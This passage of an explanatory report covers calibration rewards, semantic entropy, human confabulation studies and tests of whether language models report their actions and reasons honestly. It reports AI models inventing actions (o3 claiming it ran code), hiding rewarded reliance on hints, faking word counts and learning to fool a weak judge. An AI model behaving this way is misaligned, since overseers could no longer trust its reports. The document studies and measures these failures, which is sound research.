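The second term is zero only when the model states the true probability, so it penalizes both overstating and understating. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability accurately.

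Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage this. When the reward also includes correctness, the deliberate mistake earns 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

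If developers replaced the squared gap with a logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining, an honest report of 60% would score about 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberate mistake would score higher. The logarithmic penalty still favours accurate probabilities for any given answer, but it can outweigh the reward for being correct.

This reward does not train the model to say "I don't know". Even an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average if the model reports that chance accurately, so attempting it is slightly better than deliberately answering wrong. The user or the software can then apply a response criterion, accepting the answer only if its stated probability is high enough.

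### What the training improved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two paragraphs to answer. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack information it needed. The model reasoned about each question, answered it, discussed its uncertainty and then stated a probability.

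To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and compared each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, with more weight on bands that contain more answers. They measured resolution as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

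| Method | Correct answers on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Resolution | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

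The model with the ordinary reward seems to have given a confidence near 100% for almost every answer. Its calibration error was 0.37 and its resolution was 0.50, exactly the results it would have had if it had given 100% every time and been right 63% of the time. The new reward cut the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Resolution improved less. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24 (lower is better). The trained model scored 0.21, so its confidence was only moderately more informative than a constant.

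On the six other tests, which included trivia, mathematics and science questions, stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The model's confidence levels could also be inconsistent across separate attempts at the same question. For example, a model might answer 1987 with 70% confidence in one attempt and 1991 with 60% in another, for a total of 130%, even though at most one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues found that these totals often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks, though by less than with the ordinary reward.

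Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that discussion. Adding only "think about how sure you are" to a prompt therefore probably won't improve calibration much in models like this one.

In October 2026, *RL-ARC* extended the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. This could help when a model reaches a plausible answer through a doubtful step, since a single confidence score doesn't distinguish doubt about the reasoning from doubt about the answer.

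### Asking a model whether it knows

A model that has just written an answer may become more confident because the answer is in its context. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, avoid this by asking two questions in separate contexts. One is a trivia question, such as which city David Soul comes from, and the other is a yes-or-no question about whether the model knows the answer.

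They reward the model for the pair of replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

If the model has probability *p* of answering correctly, "yes" earns 2*p* on average and "no" always earns 1, so it should say "yes" only when *p* is above 50%. This reward teaches the model to apply that fixed threshold, whereas Damani and colleagues' reward teaches it to report the probability itself.

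The reward depends on replies from two separate runs, so it is awkward to use with ordinary training methods. Park and colleagues instead made many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scored each copy on both questions, and moved the original's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies. They then repeated the process.

They measured the results with a version of *d*′, the statistic that Ranjan and colleagues used for source judgments. This version compares how often the model outputs "yes" when its answer is right with how often it does so when its answer is wrong. A score of 1 means that about 69% of the judgments are correct, if the model has no bias towards "yes" or "no".

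| Model | *d*′ before training | *d*′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Without this training, the much larger GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Gemini still judged correctly whether it knew the answer 90.7% of the time, more often than the other two. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have done better by always claiming to know. Claude said it didn't know the answer to 17.8% of the questions, then answered about 82% of those correctly.

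A model could learn to recognise topics that sound familiar without checking what it knows about them. Park and colleagues tested for this by teaching a model invented facts and then training it to judge its knowledge of ordinary trivia. The training also improved its judgments about the invented facts. This is good evidence that the model learned more than which trivia topics are easy, but a *d*′ near 1 still leaves many mistakes.

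### Comparing repeated answers

Developers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known with a 2024 *Nature* article, "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy".

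The software samples perhaps ten answers at a temperature high enough for them to vary. Another model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go together as answers to a question about the capital of France, even though the words differ. In its simplest form, the calculation is

semantic entropy = −Σ *s* ln *s*

where *s* is the share of answers in each group and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, about 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would likewise give the maximum for three answers.

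Farquhar and colleagues found that, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored a random wrong answer higher than a random correct one about 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, did so about 69% of the time.

Semantic entropy doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a bridge opened in 1890 and a model gives 1893 in all ten of its answers, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change when the model answers the question again.

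Semantic entropy can wrongly flag correct answers as confabulations. A model asked three times to name a French city might output Lyon, Nice and Lille. All three answers are correct, but their meanings differ, so the entropy is high.

Training with the squared-error reward is more likely to handle consistent errors, because it compares each answer with the truth. A model that confidently repeats a mistake in training gets a large penalty each time. It may still be just as confident about a false belief that the training questions didn't cover. A checker therefore needs outside evidence for important claims, even when the model is confident and its answers agree.

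### How readers judge confident answers

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead readers who misunderstand it. Words such as "probably" are worse, because one reader might take the word to mean 55% and another 90%. Police have faced the same choice when recording eyewitnesses' confidence. According to Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, recommendations used to favour the eyewitnesses' own words, but more recent ones call for a scale of words or numbers.

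Stating confidence as a number does not entirely remove the problem. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) combined interviews and a survey of 1,000 people with an experiment on 5,151. People disagreed about what an AI system's "confidence" meant. In the experiment, showing confidence or sources changed how people first judged answers to gardening, mathematical and medical questions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. They were sceptical of medical answers regardless of what was displayed. Displaying confidence thus matters most when readers cannot check the answer, which is also when poor calibration can do the most harm.

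Readers also judge an answer by how confident it sounds. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes a small study in which 24 people used a chatbot whose language varied in certainty. They rated confident answers as more credible, though some became suspicious when the chatbot sounded too sure and could not support its claims. Some found it more honest when it admitted uncertainty.

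Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a 2026 study by communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The equal ratings suggest that the first chatbot's eloquence made up for its errors. Developers who train models on users' ratings could therefore reward eloquence at the expense of accuracy.

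*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a related result from Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Giving them a way to verify the answers helped make them more sceptical.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help were less likely to be taken in by its errors when the chatbot was polite. This suggests that a pleasant manner doesn't always make readers careless. Politeness, fluency and a conversational style may each affect readers differently.

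Training a model to be friendly can also make its answers less accurate. Models trained for warmth had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). Developers who change a model's style should therefore measure its accuracy and calibration again.

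Developers can test words of confidence the same way as numbers. Suppose a model uses "probably" in 200 answers to questions with known answers, and 128 of them are correct. On questions like these, its "probably" means a 64% chance of being correct. The interface could then show users that about 64 in 100 similar answers were right, which is easier to interpret than "64% confident". If the model's "almost certainly" also means about 64%, users learn nothing from the difference in wording, and the developer should retrain the model or limit it to one of the two phrases.

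## Getting a model to report its own actions and reasons

A developer can check how reliable a model's "probably" is by counting how often those answers are correct. The model's account of why it did something is harder to check, because it can sound sensible even when it has little to do with how the model reached its decision. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and they deal with it by controlling the cause of a decision and then asking people to explain the decision.

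### Stockings, swapped faces and split brains

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

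In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word association task. Learning this pair made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

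Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain themselves by inferring a likely cause from general beliefs. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read a sad scene from a novel. Some of them read it without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no better than outsiders' guesses. On this theory, people explain themselves correctly only when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

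The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson list themselves. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and some people may have been right that another factor mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately describe looking along the row from left to right without knowing that this favoured the last pair.

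People can also do much better than the stocking experiment suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent. They used people's choices to infer how those people had decided, then compared this with people's own reports. Accuracy varied but was often high, and it was higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. The attributes of a home are the kind of obvious, plausible causes that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report correctly.

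In choice blindness, people fail to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose, and may even explain why they chose it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards, and often praised features of the face they had rejected. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones. Two methods of analysing the wording found very few differences, so a listener could hardly have told the two kinds of explanation apart.

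In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice the swap and say nothing. In their computer version, which used colour photographs of various subjects, 41 participants mentioned 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly picked out more than 80% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Of the ten participants who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had knowingly given reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

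With faces, however, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even at swaps that they neither mentioned nor remembered. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had detected the swap, though pupils might react without the person being aware of it. So some explanations in these experiments were probably confabulated, while others came from people politely playing along.

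The clearest cases come from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, and it receives what appears on the right side of the visual field. Researchers can therefore show an instruction to the right hemisphere alone by flashing it on the left side. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient, P.S., who stood up after the instruction "stand up" appeared on his left. Asked why, he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

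*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a similar experiment, in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

This evidence comes from a few unusual brains, and LeDoux and colleagues note that surgery or illness may have reorganised some of them. *Reason and less* warns that split-brain confabulation may differ from ordinary ignorance of one's motives more than it resembles it. One difference is that the speaking hemisphere never received the instruction, whereas the shoppers could see where the stockings were. A language model can likewise give a false explanation because it lacks a record of what happened or because it leaves out something still in its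 context.

### Invented calculations, actions and reasons

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features produced an estimate of around 92, while another determined that the last digit was 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method but none of the method it used, so the explanation is a plausible reconstruction.

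Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, contrast the addition with another problem from the Anthropic work, which was to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. On that problem, the steps the same model reported matched those it had used.

A model can also invent actions. In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. In 71 conversations, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. In one conversation, it gave a large number and claimed to have tested that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying error, then said it had lost the original number by closing the program. Henry, the patient who said his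 four children were adopted, also defended his first invention with another.

Transluce suggested that o3 might confabulate partly because it lacks a record of its earlier reasoning. The model reasons before it answers, but the software removes this reasoning from the context before the next turn. If a user then asks how it found the number, it can no longer read the reasoning it would need to answer. The speaking hemisphere of a split-brain patient is in a similar position. The remedy is to keep the reasoning in the context or to accept "I can't see how I did that" as an answer.

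Models also give false explanations when the cause of their answer is still in the context. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on a new question, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed such a bias, and only one mentioned the bias. Like the shoppers, the models explained a choice that depended on position by describing the merits of what they chose.

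Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

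The researchers also trained models in environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The method remains useful because it doesn't depend on trusting the model. The researchers know the hint mattered because they put it there and the answer changed.

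### Whether a model can consult its own activity

A model's explanation of itself can be correct by luck, for example because its training text describes similar models. To show that a report depends on a model's internal activity, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the report changes too.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection to test whether a model could detect and name a concept added to its activity. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remaining pattern roughly represents the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report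 an injected thought before writing the word, and then name the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best strength and injected the pattern about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Without an injection, it made no false reports in 100 trials. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one of many odd failures, the model denied noticing a thought after an injection of "ocean" and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

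Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model disowns words that someone else has written at the start of its reply, a technique developers call prefilling. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally apologised and called the answer an accident.

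The model could have recognized that it didn't choose the prefilled word "bread" from the text alone, since the word did not fit the sentence. To test this, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activity while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then disowned the word less often, even though the text was the same. Injecting the concept after the word did not have a similar effect, and Lindsey compared the result with injections of unrelated words to rule out general disruption. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activity for signs that it was about to produce the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

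This is good evidence for a limited kind of source monitoring, but it also shows how to make it fail. When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word, it invented a reason for having thought of it. The same result was originally claimed for choice blindness, and here the researcher knows the model did not choose the word.

Later experiments reproduced the detection of injected concepts in models with public weights, but cast doubt on how much the models can tell about them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large models on 821 concepts. The table gives each model's highest rates at any layer, as shares of its coherent replies:

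| Model | Reported an injected thought | Named the right concept | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in the content with a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. In this report's terms, the detection may be a faithful report, while "apple" is a plausible reconstruction.

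Even the detection is less certain than it looks. At one of the better settings, injections also led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so a tendency to answer "yes" doesn't fully explain the result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports that models cannot reliably distinguish interference with their internal activity from interference with their input, so they may be detecting that something is odd without knowing where.

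The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model detects injections. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion weights detected them with 75.2% accuracy, but with only 37.9% after reading a document with relevant information about introspection. The same kind of document helped a smaller Qwen model.

Ji-An and colleagues tested which parts of a model's activity it can report. They picked one pattern of activity at a time and labelled sentences 0 or 1 by how strongly each produced that pattern in the model. After seeing labelled examples, the model had to label new sentences. It did best when the pattern had a clear meaning, such as whether the behaviour in the sentence was moral, and worse on patterns that accounted for little of the variation in its activity. Lindsey objects that a model could do this kind of task by noticing what the example sentences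 have in common, without consulting its activity.

None of these experiments tests an explanation of an ordinary decision. Naming an injected word is much simpler than reporting why one contract seemed riskier than another, and even the best model in Lindsey's tests failed at the simpler task about four times in five. When a model explains a choice, the explanation may not draw on any information about its internal states.

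### When an agent learns from its own diagnosis

A false explanation does more harm if a model later relies on it. In a method called Reflexion, an agent writes a note after each failed attempt at a task, explaining what went wrong, and software adds the note to the context for the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written while attempting household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

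On 16 of the 50 tasks that the agent had failed at least once, at least half of the notes after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes on this task were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task before every attempt.

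The simulation had told the agent only whether it had failed, so the agent had to guess why. Dixit and colleagues replaced this guesswork with a program that searched the action log for two signs of trouble: actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. The model then wrote its note from the results. With this change, 134 of 156 notes (86%) named the right object, and far fewer were copies.

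This improvement in the notes doesn't come only from the log, because the new prompt also restated the task, including the object. The better notes also didn't help much with the tasks. The agent solved 3 of the 16, compared with 2 when the researchers erased its notes before each attempt. GPT-4o mini named the right object in every note, even with the original method, and also solved only 2. The baseline is unclear because the paper counts the original agent as solving none of the 16 tasks but also gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve them.

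The two tasks that the agent solved without notes are better evidence that false notes do harm. It completed both on the first attempt; with its notes, it had needed 7 and 8 attempts. For most of the other tasks, the agent lacked the skill to succeed whatever its notes contained. An accurate diagnosis can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't teach the agent what to do instead.

### Rewarding a confession

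Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. Ordinary training makes this difficult, because an answer that admits to a shortcut may score lower than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two, which its researchers tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual training reward scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
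2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate reward model scores only how honest and complete the confession is.
4. The confession's score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for honesty. The OpenAI researchers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in.

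In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not easily count words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. The first sentence had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends partly on how often the model broke instructions. It would have concealed about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. To judge how far to trust a confession that reports no violations, a user needs to know both how often the model breaks instructions and how often it conceals doing so.

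OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. Over training, its main answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all its violations. OpenAI argues that describing what happened, with evidence, is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge. That seems reasonable for the letter, because the judge can count the words. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments were small.

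Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. Rewarding honesty can make a model disclose a problem it has detected, but it doesn't help the model detect more problems. Suppose an agent misreads a date in a contract and calculates a deadline from it. If nothing leads it to reread the contract, it will still honestly report that the deadline is correct. Checking the date against the contract would help more than increasing the reward for honesty.

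A model's explanations of its reasons are also harder to check than its reports of its actions. A judge who sees only the conversation has no evidence against Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, and would probably accept it. Training on such judgments could reward plausible explanations over accurate ones. Confessions are therefore better suited to questions such as "Did you follow the instruction?" than to "Why did you choose this?"

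### Checking an agent's account

A checker should verify actions and reasons separately. Suppose a company asks an agent to recommend one of four printer suppliers. The agent reports that it read all four quotations, looked up each supplier's accounts, and chose Dunmore because it was the cheapest.

The checker should take the actions from a log that the software writes automatically, since a log written by the model could contain the same inventions as its report:

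| Claim | What the log shows | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|
| Read all four quotations | Opened four files, but one returned no text | Read three quotations |
| Looked up each company's accounts | No search and no page opened | Did not look up any accounts |
| Dunmore was the cheapest | Dunmore had the lowest price in the three readable files | Cheapest of the three |

A log can show that the software put a file into the model's context, but not that the file affected the decision. The developer can have a program write the list of actions and leave the model to write only the parts that need explanation.

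The stated reason, that Dunmore was the cheapest, is a hypothesis about cause and effect. The checker can adapt the alteration test for citations, after replacing the unreadable file:

1. Run the original task about 20 times in fresh contexts.
2. Change the supposed cause and nothing else. Here, raise Dunmore's price so that it is no longer the cheapest.
3. Change something the model did not mention but that might matter, such as the order of the suppliers or a remark showing which one the user prefers.
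4. If no single change makes a difference, change two things together. Dunmore might be both the cheapest and the fastest to deliver, and either could be enough.

The results might look like this:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent chose Dunmore |
|---|---|
| Original, with Dunmore cheapest and listed last | 18 of 20 |
| Dunmore no longer cheapest, still listed last | 17 of 20 |
| Dunmore cheapest, listed first | 6 of 20 |

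Position affected the model's choice, as with the stockings, and price hardly mattered. The company should disregard the recommendation and compare the suppliers in several orders. If raising the price had cut the number to 3 of 20 and moving Dunmore had made no difference, the model's explanation would have been right about how it usually chooses. As with citations, it could still be wrong about a particular run.

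The checker can also use Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They can give another model the four quotations and the recommendation, without the explanation, and ask it to guess the reason. If it also answers that Dunmore was the cheapest, the first model's explanation may be no more than what anyone would assume. The explanation would then add little evidence about what happened, though it could still be true.

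A company might save these tests for choices that are expensive or that it has to justify to someone. For other choices, it can ask the model to say when a reason it gives is a guess. For example, "Dunmore was the cheapest of the three I could read, which is probably why I chose it, but I can't verify that" is a faithful report.

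## Measuring whether reports have become more honest

To check whether training a model to withhold doubtful answers has worked, a developer has to count the model's mistakes and also find out what it would have answered when it declined. The count alone isn't enough, because any model makes fewer mistakes if it answers fewer questions.

### The two-pass test

Koriat and Goldsmith got this information from their students by making them answer every question first and letting them skip questions only on a second attempt. The procedure needs few changes for a model:

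1. Ask each question in a fresh context. Require an answer and a probability that it is correct, even if the model has to guess. This is the forced pass.
2. Ask each question again in a new context, and allow "I don't know". State what a correct answer earns and what a wrong one loses. This is the free pass.
3. For every question the model declined in the free pass, look up whether its forced answer was right.

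Suppose a developer starts with model A and trains two new versions, B and C, by different methods. All three get 60 of 100 questions right in the forced pass. In the free pass, the results are:

| Model | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 70 | 54 | 16 | 77% | 6 |
| B | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 6 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 24 |

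B and C are equally accurate when they answer, but B withheld 6 answers that would have been right, while C withheld 24. B has become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, whereas C has mostly become less likely to answer.

The free pass alone could not show this. If C had known only 36 of the answers, withholding the other 60 would have been ideal. The forced pass rules that out, because C got another 24 questions right when it had to answer.

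The probabilities from the forced pass help locate the problem. If C gave much higher probabilities to its 60 right answers than to its 40 wrong ones, its monitoring is good, and C needs a better rule for using that monitoring.

Two practical difficulties arise with models. A model trained to decline may say "I don't know" even in the forced pass. The tester can then repeat the question or offer a choice of answers. A model may also give different answers in the two passes, so a right answer in the first doesn't prove that the model would have answered correctly in the second. Showing the model its forced answer and asking whether to submit it keeps the answer fixed, but seeing the answer may make the model more confident. Running each pass several times instead avoids this effect and shows how often the answers change.

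### Separating better judgment from more caution

Signal detection theory quantifies the difference between B and C. It represents the model's confidence in its right answers as one bell curve and its confidence in its wrong answers as another, further to the left. The response criterion is a vertical line across both curves, and the model gives every answer to the right of it. Better monitoring moves the curves apart, while more caution only moves the line to the right.

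The distance between the curves is *d*′, the statistic that Ranjan and colleagues used for source judgments:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers given) − *z*(share of wrong answers given)

The position of the line, relative to the midpoint between the curves, is

caution = −½ × [*z*(share of right answers given) + *z*(share of wrong answers given)]

A positive number means the model leans towards withholding, and a negative number means it leans towards answering. For B, the shares are 54/60 and 6/40, so *d*′ is 1.28 + 1.04 = 2.32.

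| Model | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | *d*′ | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

C has the same *d*′ as A, so training did not improve C's monitoring. The developer might have got the same result by telling A to be stricter.

Whether C is still an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *c*, A scores 54 − 16*c* and C scores 36 − 4*c*, so C is better only when *c* is above 1.5. B scores 54 − 6*c*, which is better than A at any penalty and better than C at any penalty below 9. Above 9, B and C both score below zero, so withholding every answer would be better.

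Koriat and Goldsmith warn that the usual signal detection method doesn't fit free report. The method comes from tests in which people say whether they have seen each item before, so a single number measures both what they remember and how well they judge it. But in free report, a witness might remember very little and still know exactly which details to trust. The forced pass deals with this objection by measuring knowledge separately, so *d*′ describes only how well the model chooses what to report.

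The formulas also assume that both curves have the same bell shape. A tester can avoid that assumption by measuring resolution directly from the forced-pass probabilities, as Damani and colleagues did. As Koriat and Goldsmith point out, someone who gave 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one would have perfect resolution and very poor calibration, so a report should include both measures.

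A hundred questions are enough for a clear example but too few for a strong test. B's *d*′ is 0.78 higher than C's, with a standard error of about 0.46, so the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 0.14.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o provides real data for the same calculation. Assuming the model's answers stayed the same when it could withhold them, it gave 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. This corresponds to a *d*′ of only about 0.26, compared with 0 for withholding answers at random.

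### How a test can mislead

A model can learn to sound uncertain without learning when it should be. Suppose training leads model A, which never used to express doubt, to add "I could be wrong" to half of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. The warning would then appear on 50% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so it wouldn't help a reader tell them apart. A tester who checked only the wrong answers would see the rise from zero to 50% and could mistake it for progress. To measure how well a warning separates wrong answers from right ones, the tester can calculate *d*′ from how often it accompanies each.

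Another problem is contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data. The model then gets more of them right and has good reason to be confident, so both its knowledge and its monitoring look better than on new questions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends adding fresh items alongside any fixed public ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, removed the public questions from its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, in October. Contamination doesn't seem to have distorted that test much. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, while memorisation should have made their public scores higher.

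Errors in the answer key distort the measured error rates of good models the most. Suppose 3 of B's 6 answers marked wrong were actually right. B's accuracy would then be 95%, and its measured error rate would be twice the true one. The model is often confident in such answers, so they also look like the worst kind of failure. If a developer trained on that key, the model would become less confident in correct answers or learn to repeat the key's mistakes. A person should reread the most confident "errors" before anyone uses the results.

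Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) corrected the answer keys for two questions about long documents and updated the language model that compares answers with the key. The company warns that scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable. A developer who tested model A with the old version and model B with the new one would not know how much of a difference in scores came from the change in the test.

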